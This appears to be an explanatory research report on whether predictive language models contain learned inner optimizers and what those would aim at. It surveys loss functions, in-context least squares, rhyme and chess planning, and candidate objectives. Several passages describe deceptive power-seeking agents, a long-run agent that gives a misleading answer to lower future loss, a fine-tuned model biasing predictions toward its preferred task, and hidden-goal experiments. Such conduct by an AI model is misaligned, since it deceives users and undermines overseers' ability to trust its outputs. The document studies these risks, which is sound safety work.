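# What an optimizer learned inside a predictive model would aim at

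## Prediction, loss and optimizers that training can produce

A language model is a neural network that reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to each possible next word. Companies make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a network on an enormous body of text (pretraining) and then adjusting its behaviour in a smaller second round (fine-tuning). Training finds a working procedure for getting from the text to the probabilities, rather than an engineer writing one. That procedure could include a search, which compares options and picks among them by some standard. If it does, the standard might be predicting the next word correctly, producing text that looks like the training text, or bringing about some state of the world. Researchers disagree about which to expect.

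### What the loss rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and computes an error called the cross-entropy. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard form, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, summed over the training corpus. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average, the next-token loss. Gradient descent then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

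A model's average loss is lowest when its predicted probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Suppose that after a certain phrase the next token is "mat" 80% of the time and "rug" the other 20%. A model that gives "mat" a probability of 0.8 and "rug" 0.2 has a loss of −ln 0.8 = 0.223 when "mat" comes next and −ln 0.2 = 1.609 when "rug" does. Its average loss is 0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Raising the probability of "mat" to 0.9 reduces the loss on "mat" but increases the loss on "rug" by more, so the average rises to 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.545. Lowering it to 0.7 also raises the average, to 0.526.

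The same result holds for any true frequency p. If the model assigns probability q, the average loss is −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), and its slope is zero only at q = p, where the loss is lowest. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. According to *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025), only the true distribution gets the best expected value under a strictly proper score, and the logarithmic score used in the next-token loss is one example.

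So the loss favours probabilities that match how often each continuation appears in text, even when the text is wrong. If most pages complete some sentence with a popular error, the best prediction puts most of its probability on that error. The loss also depends only on the probability the network outputs, so a network that recalls a frequency of 0.8 gets the same score as one that reaches 0.8 by reasoning.

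### Search inside a trained network

Most of the vocabulary for what might happen inside a trained model comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective the system itself explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for weights that give a low loss, and a trained network might be one too. In this report, an inner optimizer is a search process of this kind inside a trained model, and its inner objective is the criterion by which it picks. The paper uses the terms mesa-optimizer and mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below". It calls the whole network a mesa-optimizer if the network runs such a search, and warns against picturing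 a small agent inside the network.

The usual example is evolution, which selected human ancestors for leaving descendants and produced brains that plan and choose. People use those brains to pursue food, company and status, with little thought for how many copies of their genes they pass on. Someone who decides not to have children may achieve their own goals while failing at what evolution selected for.

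The definition depends on mechanism, so good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably holds water in a bottle but doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. A network can likewise reach a low loss with no search inside it. A predictor could be a large collection of learned rules of thumb, which is roughly how Hubinger and colleagues view plants. It could also contain several small searches, each with a narrow criterion and active only on some inputs, rather than one optimizer with a single goal.

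The 2019 paper uses a toy model to show why training might produce a network that searches. It measures optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. Training has P bits to use on N kinds of situation, each of which needs different behavior. It can use f(x) of those bits to build a network that performs x bits of search when it runs, and divide the rest evenly among the N situations as fixed habits. Each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N + x bits. If each further bit of search takes more training bits to build than the last, the best x is where f′(x) = N, the point at which one further bit of search takes N bits of training. N is small for tic-tac-toe, where fixed rules are enough, but enormous for the text of the internet, so the toy model favors more search there.

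The model makes many questionable assumptions, as its authors say, and it ignores an important constraint on training. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it needs a path along which the loss falls more or less all the way, and half a search algorithm may not improve prediction at all. However, representing planning helps predict human writing in a way that it doesn't help predict rainfall, because people plan. A network that can work out what a planner will do next could use the same machinery for other tasks. At least one kind of inner search is no longer just speculation, since *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) argues that transformers, the standard design for language models, can learn from next-token training to fit a small model to each sequence while reading it.

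### The loss, the inner objective and the character

Discussions of what a language model "wants" tend to confuse three things: the predictions it makes, the loss used to train it, and any optimizer that training produces inside it. A model halfway through a con man's letter in a crime novel may give high probability to a lie because the con man would probably tell one. During training, the loss measures how much probability the model gave to the word that actually came next, and the model's parameters are adjusted to reduce that loss. Training could also produce an optimizer inside the model, meaning a process that searches for outputs that score well on some objective. That objective could differ from both the con man's goal and the training loss.

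The loss is a number that the training process computes from the model's probability for the next token. It is computed outside the network and has no further effect on the network's behavior once training stops.

A good predictor continuing a con man's letter has to represent, in some form, his goal of getting the money, because the next sentence depends on it. A page later it may be continuing the victim's diary or a police report, and then it has to represent other people's goals just as well. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a pretrained model to an author who must understand each character's psychology to write the story. On this account, the helpful assistant that people chat with is one of these characters, which fine-tuning selects and refines. Marks and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

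An inner objective, if there is one, would be the criterion that a search inside the network uses to choose its results, such as how well each of several readings of the plot explains the letter so far. It would belong to that search rather than to the training process or the con man. A network could model the con man's greed in detail without containing any search, or it could contain a search whose criterion has nothing to do with greed.

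Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, and the model filled in that the goal was making paperclips. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the fine-tuning would have encouraged that particular goal. Paperclips are the stock example in stories of AI gone wrong, and the model seems to have picked a likely secret for an AI character to have. The answer is therefore useful evidence about the character but very little evidence about any inner objective.

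Researchers disagree about whether the network has goals beyond those of the characters it plays, and Marks and colleagues lay out a range of views. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the characters, and any goals belong to the characters. At the other end, the network is a "shoggoth" (a tentacled monster from horror fiction) that has its own goals and plays the assistant to pursue them. Between these views is a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character to run. If fine-tuning rewarded keeping users engaged, a router might learn to switch characters whenever a user's interest flagged. The router would then be close to a small inner optimizer for engagement, even if none of the characters cared about engagement.

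In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received an unfinished message from a user about to flip a coin. On heads the user would ask for a dice probability, and on tails for a program to work out how best to poison a city's water supply. The model had to predict the user's next word rather than the assistant's reply. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the fine-tuned model kept favouring the outcome that leads to the task Claude prefers, while the pretrained model underneath typically stayed near 50%. For a fair coin, the fine-tuned model's 88% and 1% give an average loss of about 2.37 nats, against 0.69 for an even split, so something besides next-token accuracy was shaping its probabilities. The result fits either a preference in the network itself or the assistant's traits leaking into text that other people are supposed to have written. Anthropic's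 *persona selection model*, the company's summary of this work, also leaves open whether fine-tuning adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

### Why good predictions do not reveal the objective

Suppose that a predictor does contain an inner optimizer. Its objective could belong to one of three broad families. The first is accuracy: the search picks whatever probabilities will score best against the next token. The second is a proxy objective, a standard tied to the data that goes along with accuracy in training without being the same thing. The example in Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, is the grammaticality of sentences, one entry in a list of candidates that runs from loose heuristics to a deceptive agent seeking power. The third family is world-directed. Here the objective concerns how things turn out beyond the correctness of the present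 prediction, and the model predicts well because doing so serves that end. (An aim of predicting accurately over the long run belongs here too, since it reaches past the prediction at hand.)

Watching what the model does on the training data can't show what an optimizer inside it aims at, because an optimizer from any of the three families can give the same probabilities there. The 2019 paper gives a simple example in which an agent learns to find the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. The agent would earn the same rewards in all of these mazes whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red. To tell which goal it had learned, we would need a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere.

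Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize this by defining training as ambiguous between its official objective and another objective if the two have exactly the same best policies on every training distribution. They then prove that if training may return any agent that does as well as possible on those distributions, and the two objectives diverge substantially elsewhere, training may return an agent that competently pursues the other objective there. In one of their examples, which is close to ordinary prediction, a model learns to label code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could have learned to predict whether the code works or what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ only on bugs that the engineer would miss.

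The lemma is weaker than it may sound. It follows almost directly from the definitions, establishes only a possibility without giving its probability, and assumes a training process that does not favour any of several equally good agents over the others. Real training, however, has an inductive bias, a tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit equally well. Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, said in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that this bias decides between two objectives when they produce the same behaviour in training. The proof shows that low loss is not a good reason for confidence in a model's inner objective, but it does not show that inner objectives go wrong.

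Experiments are consistent with this, though none of them measures an inner objective. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), reward-trained agents in small games did well on levels where the true goal and a proxy required the same behavior. Where the two required different behavior, some agents did badly at the true goal but scored well on the proxy, which the researchers had never used for training. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studied a next-token predictor, a transformer trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted unseen orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the gravitational forces involved and looked for the formula that best described its answers. They got a different, nonsensical law for each of five samples of galaxies,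 and never Newton's. Inferring from the accurate predictions that the model worked by computing gravity would therefore have been a mistake.

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) kept the task of predicting orbits but varied how much of the past the transformer could see. Given a long history, it fitted ellipses to the whole path, as Kepler did, but given only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. The prediction task evidently leaves much of the method open. Ellipses and forces are methods rather than goals, but an inner objective would also be part of the method.

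In use, a model gets inputs that were not in its training data, such as new questions and dates later than any in the corpus. The loss no longer corrects it, so its behaviour depends on whatever procedure training installed. Hubinger and colleagues (the 2023 group) argue that if prediction training is all one knows about a model, there is nothing one can safely do with it, because its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary. That is logically right but too pessimistic as a forecast, since language models handle a great many unfamiliar inputs sensibly. The 2019 paper describes a narrower danger, in which the model's skill carries over to new inputs but its objective does not. An inner optimizer with the wrong objective would keep searching competently for the wrong thing, whereas a bundle of rules of thumb given a strange input will often produce rubbish that people can notice.

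Training the model further on each new input as it arrives helps only to a limited extent. Hubinger argued on AXRP that the correction comes only after the model has acted, so its response to each new input still depends on how the earlier training generalised, and some mistakes may be too large to undo. If no page in the corpus answers a question, an optimizer aiming at accuracy would give the probabilities for what a page answering it would most likely contain, including any mistakes. One aiming at plausible-looking text might settle for an answer that reads well. One aiming at an outcome in the world would have reason to give whichever answer led to that outcome.

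## Optimizers found inside trained predictors

The best-understood inner optimizer in a trained predictor fits a simple rule to each sequence it reads. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* explains how it does this, using small transformers that learned only to predict the next element of artificial sequences. Other researchers have found signs of planning in language models that write rhymes, in a chess network and in a program that solves a box-pushing puzzle. Some of these systems learned by prediction and others by reward, so they are not equally strong evidence about predictors.

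### Least squares inside a transformer

The researchers generated their sequences with a computer. Each element is a list of numbers (a vector), and in the simplest version the next element is the current one multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise. Each sequence has its own random matrix, so a network can't predict well by memorising matrices and has to work out the rule from the earlier elements.

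Least squares is the textbook way to do that. Take a candidate matrix Φ and score it by

L(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖sᵢ₊₁ − Φsᵢ‖²

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the elements and the sum runs over all the steps seen so far. L adds up half the squared error that Φ would have made on each past step. The paper's hypothesis is that a trained transformer does this while it reads. It holds a version of Φ in its activations (the temporary numbers it computes for each input), improves Φ by gradient descent on L, and uses the result to predict the next element. In that case Φ is what the inner optimizer searches over and L is its inner objective.

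A single attention layer, the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions, can carry out one such step. Suppose the sequence is 1, 2, 4, so that the next number should be 8, and start from Φ = 0. The slope of L there is −(1×2 + 2×4) = −10, so a step of size 0.1 moves Φ to 1, and the prediction is 1×4 = 4. Attention reaches the same 4 without ever writing Φ down. It multiplies the current element, 4, by each earlier one to get weights of 4 and 8. It then applies those weights to the elements that came next, 2 and 4, which gives 4×2 + 8×4 = 40, and the step size of 0.1 turns this into 4. In general, one step of size η from zero predicts η Σ (sᵢ·sₜ) sᵢ₊₁, where sₜ is the current element. This is the formula for a layer of linear attention, a simplified kind that leaves out the softmax function normally applied to the weights. (A step of 0.2 would have given Φ = 2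 and the right answer, but the best step size depends on the sequence, and training has to fix it in advance.)

The proof shows only that a layer could do this. In experiments, trained one-layer networks reached the same loss as one well-tuned gradient step, and their weights had the pattern given in the proof. Six-layer networks were harder to interpret. Their weights were regular enough that 16 numbers could replace 3,200 in each attention head with almost no drop in performance, but the resulting formula didn't look like any familiar algorithm.

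The researchers therefore turned to probes, simple linear models trained to estimate a quantity from a network's activations. They looked for two quantities that, according to the theory, should build up gradually. One was the next element. The other was the current element after "preconditioning", a rescaling that lets a single gradient step reach the least-squares solution. The probes recovered both more accurately from later layers and with more context.

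Standard transformers, which use softmax attention, behaved in much the same way. The proof assumes that each position already holds an element together with the one before it, and the first layer learned to do this pairing. At position 50, for example, a probe could recover element 49 almost perfectly. From the second layer on, the researchers could replace softmax attention with linear attention and lose almost no accuracy, provided the elements had enough dimensions. As context grew, the error of a seven-layer transformer also fell almost exactly as it does for seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which the researchers had tuned for accuracy and not to match the transformer. Matching error curves would be weak evidence alone, since different good methods can make similar errors, but together with the probes and the one-layer weights they are strong evidence that the transformer learned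 a similar method.

As a further test, the researchers built an attention layer, called the mesa-layer, that solves the least-squares problem exactly, with a small penalty on large entries in Φ. If ordinary layers approach this solution a step at a time, one mesa-layer should match many ordinary layers. A two-layer network, with one ordinary layer to pair up the elements and one mesa-layer to solve the problem, beat every other model they tried, and ordinary transformers came closer to its performance as they got deeper. The hypothesis could have failed this test, but the result mainly shows that least squares suits the data. Evidence that ordinary transformers use least squares has to come from examining their internals.

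The most telling evidence about the inner objective comes from regression problems, which the transformers had not trained on. The problems took the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, where each y depends on the x before it and each new x is random. Predictions improved as examples came in, but they stayed worse than they could have been. The first layer still paired every element with its predecessor, so the inner optimizer was also fitting each new x to the unrelated y before it. Training a separator token to put between the examples helped considerably. So the inner objective was to predict each element from the one before, which was right for the training sequences. In a mild, harmless version of the red door problem, the optimizer kept this objective on inputs where nearly half of the pairs were unrelated.

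Training doesn't have to produce this algorithm. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that it does under rather narrow conditions: one layer of linear attention, starting weights in a convenient diagonal pattern, and sequences whose first element meets a symmetry condition (independent coordinates centred on zero are enough). Training then converges to a model that takes exactly one gradient step on L, starting from Φ = 0.

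The resulting optimizer can predict poorly. If the first elements come from a normal distribution, its predictions average only a fifth of the true next value, however long the context is. In this setup, a coordinate of size x keeps that size throughout the sequence. With a long context, one gradient step predicts the true value multiplied by cx², where c is the learned step size, which is correct only when x² = 1/c. Squared error gives large coordinates the most weight, so training settles on c = E[x⁴]/E[x⁶], where E means the average. For a normal distribution with variance σ², that is 1/(5σ²), so the average of cx² is 1/5. If every sequence instead starts with a single non-zero coordinate of fixed size, the same step size works for all of them and the predictions become exact.

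Zheng and colleagues also considered sequences that always start with a vector of ones, for which training generally doesn't produce plain gradient descent. In their simulations, it seems to produce a rescaled variant instead. So even for one layer and one kind of loss, the inner algorithm depends on details of the data. The theorem doesn't cover deeper networks, which can take more steps.

*MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) later used the mesa-layer in language models of up to a billion parameters. Each mesa-layer solves its own least-squares problem at every token. The solver works in rounds and can stop once its answer is close enough, which took about 9 rounds on average and performed as well as always running 30. The largest model reached an average perplexity of 13.79 on six collections of text, against 13.87 for Gated DeltaNet, a strong rival that also has a fixed-size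 memory. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) The MesaNet model roughly matched a transformer on perplexity but was much worse at recalling details from the context, with 41.8% accuracy against the transformer's 52.3%.

Engineers wrote the solver in a MesaNet, and von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that training discovers only the objectives. It does this by setting which quantities each layer treats as inputs and which as targets. MesaNet is therefore not evidence that training builds optimizers unaided, but it does show that solving many small fitting problems helps predict real text.

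Their analysis also shows why it is hard to infer an objective from a mechanism. A linear attention layer takes a gradient step on the squared error L, but the same step is also a gradient step on a different loss, which rewards Φsᵢ for pointing the same way as sᵢ₊₁. In the example with 1, 2 and 4, that second loss is −10Φ. Both losses have a slope of −10 at zero, so a single step from zero is the same for both. Later steps differ, because the slope of L shrinks to zero at Φ = 2 while the slope of the other loss stays at −10 and Φ keeps growing. The results with several layers are therefore much stronger evidence that transformers minimise L than the one-layer result is.

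### Words chosen ahead of time

Least-squares fitting uses what the network has already read, whereas planning would mean working out something later in the sequence and letting it affect what comes before. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found that features (patterns of activity that stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, contrary to their guess that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the middle of the line had changed to suit the new ending.

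The team also injected a planned word into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. However, Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the team found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. Claude 3.5 Haiku had also been fine-tuned, so its behaviour can't show what prediction alone produces.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including many that had only been pretrained. They averaged a model's activations over first lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference at a single token near the end of a new first line. When the difference favoured "-ight", a model that would have ended its second line with "sing" wrote about "a golden light" instead, and the wording changed several words before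 the rhyme. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in these models, even at one billion parameters. They also found that fine-tuned models rhymed better than their pretrained versions.

That conclusion seems too strong. Changing the stored sound of the first line's last word would change the rhyme even in a model that didn't plan and just looked the sound up at the end of the second line. The evidence for planning has to come from the words in between. Maar and colleagues tested these words by removing the first line and the final word and asking the model to complete what was left. All the models restored the right rhyme more often than chance, though that is an easy standard to meet.

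In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) say that a model plans only if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to write a context that fits it. In their simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "an" rather than "a" because "accountant" is coming. Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it should. The two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the coming noun made models that had been getting "an" right do worse, and boosting those features fivefold made models that had been failing do better.

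The results for couplets were weaker. Hanna and Ameisen could get the larger models to use a new rhyme about 40% of the time by altering the rhyme features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. In most cases the model seems to have started the second line with little planning, detected near the end that a rhyme was due, and then retrieved the sound from the first line. A few lines did involve planning over a short phrase. In one, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night".

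*Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that model size matters. Ma and Rui trained one probe to predict the coming rhyme from activity at the line break, and another from activity at the first word after it. If the model plans the rhyme at the line break, the line-break probe should be more accurate. In the Gemma-3 family, its advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. They then replaced activations to see which models used the information at the line break. Only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma did, so a probe can evidently find a rhyme there even when the model doesn't use it.

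Jacopin looked for a plan at the line break in models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and found none. Boosting a word's features at that point made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples and did not change the rhyme. Replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that rhymed differently changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. He thinks this limits where Anthropic's result applies but does not refute it, since his models were far smaller and he had to find their features by a different method. Small models seem to look up a rhyme when they need it, and planning a whole line ahead is rare until models get much larger.

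It is less clear what a rhyme plan optimizes. "Rabbit" and "habit" are both active and one of them wins, but nobody has located a score that the model uses to compare them. The obvious guess is that the model favours whatever makes the text most probable. Poets often have the rhyme in mind before they reach it, so working out the ending early helps to predict the words that lead up to it. On this reading the "rabbit" feature is a guess about where the poem is going, and it works as a plan only because the model is now writing the poem. (How much the loss on later words shapes earlier computation is a separate question, which researchers can study by training without gradients to earlier positions.)

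### Looking ahead on a board

Games make look-ahead easier to study because the researcher knows which future moves are good. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. The full program searches through many possible continuations, but Jenner and colleagues used only the network, which assigns a probability to each legal move in a single pass. Without search, the network still plays at a rating of more than 2600 on the chess site Lichess. They chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, reasoning that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough to solve them.

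The solution to each puzzle starts with a move, the opponent's reply and a second move by the same player. The network seems to store information about that second move on its target square, where the piece will land. When the researchers overwrote the activity on that square with activity from a slightly altered position, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most influential other square, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average. A probe predicted the second move's target square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. The researchers also found one attention head that often moves information from the second move's target square to the first move's.

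Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line of play, so they can't say whether the network compares alternatives, and they call what they found look-ahead rather than search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) presents evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves and processes positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions.

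This network learned by supervised training on the search records of an earlier Leela model, so it is in effect a predictor of what a chess search would conclude. That makes it some of the best evidence for the argument that predicting planners teaches planning, but it leaves the inner objective ambiguous. The earlier program searched for winning moves, so a network that looked for winning moves and one that looked for the moves the program would favour would nearly always choose the same move. They should differ where the earlier program consistently misjudged certain kinds of position, but Jenner and colleagues didn't test for that. The result also doesn't come purely from predicting human data, since a search algorithm had already done the planning that the network learned to predict.

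*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to a full search, but in a system that learned from reward. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can easily get a box permanently stuck. Its designers gave it no explicit model of how the puzzle works. Using probes, the researchers could tell, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together, these predictions often formed complete routes from boxes to targets.

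As the agent computed, it extended several routes at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some examples it dropped an obvious route that turned out to be blocked and built a longer one. Its plans got better when the researchers made it wait for five moves before acting. The researchers could also change a plan directly. In levels where the agent could walk either a short or a long route, adding activity for the long route to the last layer made the agent take it 98.8% of the time. The same kind of intervention on a box's route worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random activity of similar strength.

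This case looks most like the usual picture of an inner optimizer, which considers options, rejects bad ones, and acts on the result. However, the evidence that the agent evaluates its plans comes mostly from individual examples, and nobody has extracted the standard it uses. The agent is also not a predictor, since training rewarded it for what happened after its moves. It shows that a network can learn to search without being given a search procedure, but pretraining might still do little to teach a language model to search for outcomes.

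### From local searches to lasting goals

These findings are arguably little evidence about optimizers with goals in the ordinary sense. Among the systems that learned by prediction, researchers have written down an inner objective only for the small sequence models. That objective, L, measures how well Φ fits the sequence so far, and the network starts over with a new Φ for each new sequence. The rule for scoring Φ lasts because it is built into the weights, but it always refers to the current sequence.

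The search is also limited to varying Φ. An optimizer that could choose its own data might prefer a sequence of all zeros, which would be extremely easy to predict, but gradient descent on L can't change the elements of the sequence. A better solver for the same problem would just fit the sequence better. An optimizer that tries to make the world predictable would need a different set of options as well as a different objective.

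There is also little sign of a general planner that could be pointed at any goal. Hanna and Ameisen found that models use different mechanisms for "an accountant" and for rhyming couplets, and they suggest that models learn planning abilities piecemeal, starting with the ones that reduce the loss most. A single pass leaves little room for a long search. In the sequence models, each layer does roughly one step of the optimization, so a seven-layer network gets about seven steps. A language model that writes out its reasoning can search for much longer, but then at least part of the search is in the text.

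The reply is that people doubted networks would learn search machinery at all, since they could have relied entirely on rules of thumb. The sequence models learned to optimize from next-element prediction alone. The chess network learned to look ahead by being trained to predict the results of search, and no one had designed it as a demonstration. Jenner and colleagues describe it as an existence proof for complex algorithms in networks trained for ordinary purposes, though they add that it doesn't allow immediate conclusions about language models. Once the machinery exists, something else, most obviously fine-tuning, might redirect it.

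This reply is right about search, and it should raise estimates of how likely a large predictor is to contain some. It gives much weaker support to the claim that the search would have a lasting goal. The evidence from prediction-trained models fits an objective of accuracy, or a very close proxy such as predicting each element from the one before. Hanna and Ameisen also give a reason to expect more planning after reward training. In pretraining, a model that fails to plan for "an" still gets the correct word from the training text and continues from there, whereas a model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from its mistakes.

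However, the evidence is skewed towards plans that researchers knew how to look for. They chose rhymes, chess moves and box routes because they could say in advance what a plan would look like, and a probe for rhymes will not detect an objective about anything else. Hanna and Ameisen discuss how to detect a hidden goal that no single word reveals. A researcher would have to start from a broader action, such as a refusal or a suggestion, find the corresponding direction in the model's activations, and trace its causes backwards. They think this is possible, but few researchers have tried it.

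## The candidate objectives and what separates them

A language model that predicts well could be doing many different things inside, and only some of them involve a goal. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues list nine possibilities, which fall into four groups:

- Aimed at accuracy: an agent that minimises its loss on the present token; a "general inductor", which considers every process that could be producing its data; and a predictor with a fixed idea of where in the world its data comes from.
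- Tied to the data: an agent that optimizes a proxy such as grammatical correctness.
- Directed at the world: an agent that maximises its accuracy over the long run, and a deceptive agent that predicts well only in order to gain power later.
- Without a goal: a loose collection of heuristics; a model of which tokens tend to follow which; and a simulator that picks from a repertoire of people and imitates one of them.

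The general inductor and the fixed predictor aim at accuracy only in a loose sense. They estimate what is likely to come next and output that estimate, without having to compare possible outputs as an agent does.

### The four that Hubinger and colleagues rule out

Hubinger and colleagues keep only structures that could predict well enough to handle other cognitive tasks at a human level or above. They think this rules out the proxy agent and all three structures without a goal, but some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

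They reject loose heuristics because predicting people should take some optimization. This argument is weak, since a collection of heuristics can include small searches that each do one job, and the piecemeal planning found in language models looks rather like that. They concede in a footnote that some versions remain plausible, provided those versions allow for mechanisms as complex as induction heads (parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it).

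Vafa and colleagues found another reason for doubt when they studied transformers trained on the board game Othello. When adapted to new tasks, these transformers tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, not the whole board position. Liu and colleagues trace part of the orbit predictor's failure to a design choice. The original setup cut each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the transformer had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. These systems show that a model can predict very accurately using a patchwork of heuristics, but they all fall far short of human-level generality, so they don't establish what a much more capable predictor would do.

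The case against a mere model of token transitions is much stronger. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, which are small random machines that move between hidden states and emit a letter at each move. To predict the letters as well as possible, one has to keep track of the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities together are called the belief state. If the row vector η is the current belief state, and the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ holds, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second and emitting letter x, then the belief state after seeing x is ηT⁽ˣ⁾ divided by the sum of its entries.

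The team used 40 such machines and designed 30 of them themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data. Each string was 20,000 letters long, and the models' predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000. Linear probes could then read the belief state from the activations, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the team overwrote this part of the activations with an unrelated belief, the predictions became much worse. Their other interventions on the same part left the predictions about as good as before.

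One family of machines can't distinguish the two hypotheses, because its belief states carry exactly the same information as its next-letter probabilities. The smallest model also did poorly on many of the strings. A machine with a handful of hidden states is a long way from the world, too. Still, these models were tracking something behind the letters, which a table of what usually follows what would not do. (From the outside, any predictor is a model of token transitions, so this entry in the list only excludes anything if it means a shallow one.)

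Hubinger and colleagues argue against the simulator on the grounds that human behaviour isn't well defined without an environment. Nobody can predict an angry reply to an email without some idea of what the email was about. But this counts only against a simulator that represents one person and no surroundings. They expect a model to represent a writer's immediate surroundings in more detail than distant events, which is close to a simulator of a person and their surroundings. The persona account that Marks and colleagues gave in 2026 likewise treats characters as something a predictive model represents. A model could well be both a predictor of the world and a simulator of characters.

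They think a proxy agent is plausible early in training, but that an agent aiming at prediction itself would eventually score better, so more training should shift the agent's aim from the proxy toward prediction. Training can do this only if, somewhere in the training data, the output that best satisfies the proxy differs from the most accurate one.

### Cameras and outputs

Hubinger and colleagues compare the five remaining structures by asking which "camera" the system tracks and how it gets from the expected camera readings to an output. The term comes from a thought experiment by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model predicts what a camera will show in a vault that holds a diamond. If a thief takes the diamond and puts up a screen with a picture of it, the camera shows the same thing as if the diamond were safe. A good predictor of the camera therefore needs a model of both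 the vault and how the vault produces the camera's image.

For a language model, the camera is the whole process by which people write online about events in the world and those web pages are scraped, filtered and turned into the tokens in the corpus. The paper describes the predictor as a network of hidden states from which it infers likely observations. In a comment on the online version, one of the team says this is only a way to think about predictors, and they don't expect to find such a network inside a real one.

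An agent minimising its present loss chooses the probabilities that should give the lowest loss, given what it expects the training set to contain. Its values are myopic because it cares only about the present score, but it could still think about the distant future if that helped it predict the current token.

An agent maximising long-run accuracy has a broader objective, which covers all the prompts it will get over a long period and the correct continuation of each. It chooses a whole policy, which may include bad predictions. Suppose an honest answer has a loss of 0.5 nats and leads to ten further questions with a loss of 2 nats each, for a total of 20.5. A misleading answer has a loss of 3 nats but leads people to ask ten easier questions with a loss of 1 nat each, for a total of 13. The long-run agent gives the misleading answer, whereas the present-loss agent gives the honest one.

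For a power-seeking agent, the camera measures how well its goal is being met. If the goal is to make paperclips, the camera counts paperclips. The agent then chooses the output that will cause the best reading. During training, it predicts well because gradient descent would change it if it predicted badly.

A general inductor has many hypotheses about its camera, potentially every process that a computer could run to generate data. It weights them by Bayes' rule and averages their predictions. Suppose source A is "pages on these websites up to 2022" and source B is "any text that reaches this model". The odds of A against B after seeing data D are

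P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)].

If both sources give the training text the same probability, the last ratio is 1, and no amount of training text will move the odds from where the inductor's prior put them. One source on the inductor's list could be a simulation run by some future AI, and that AI could change the simulation to make the inductor predict almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues call this danger anthropic capture.

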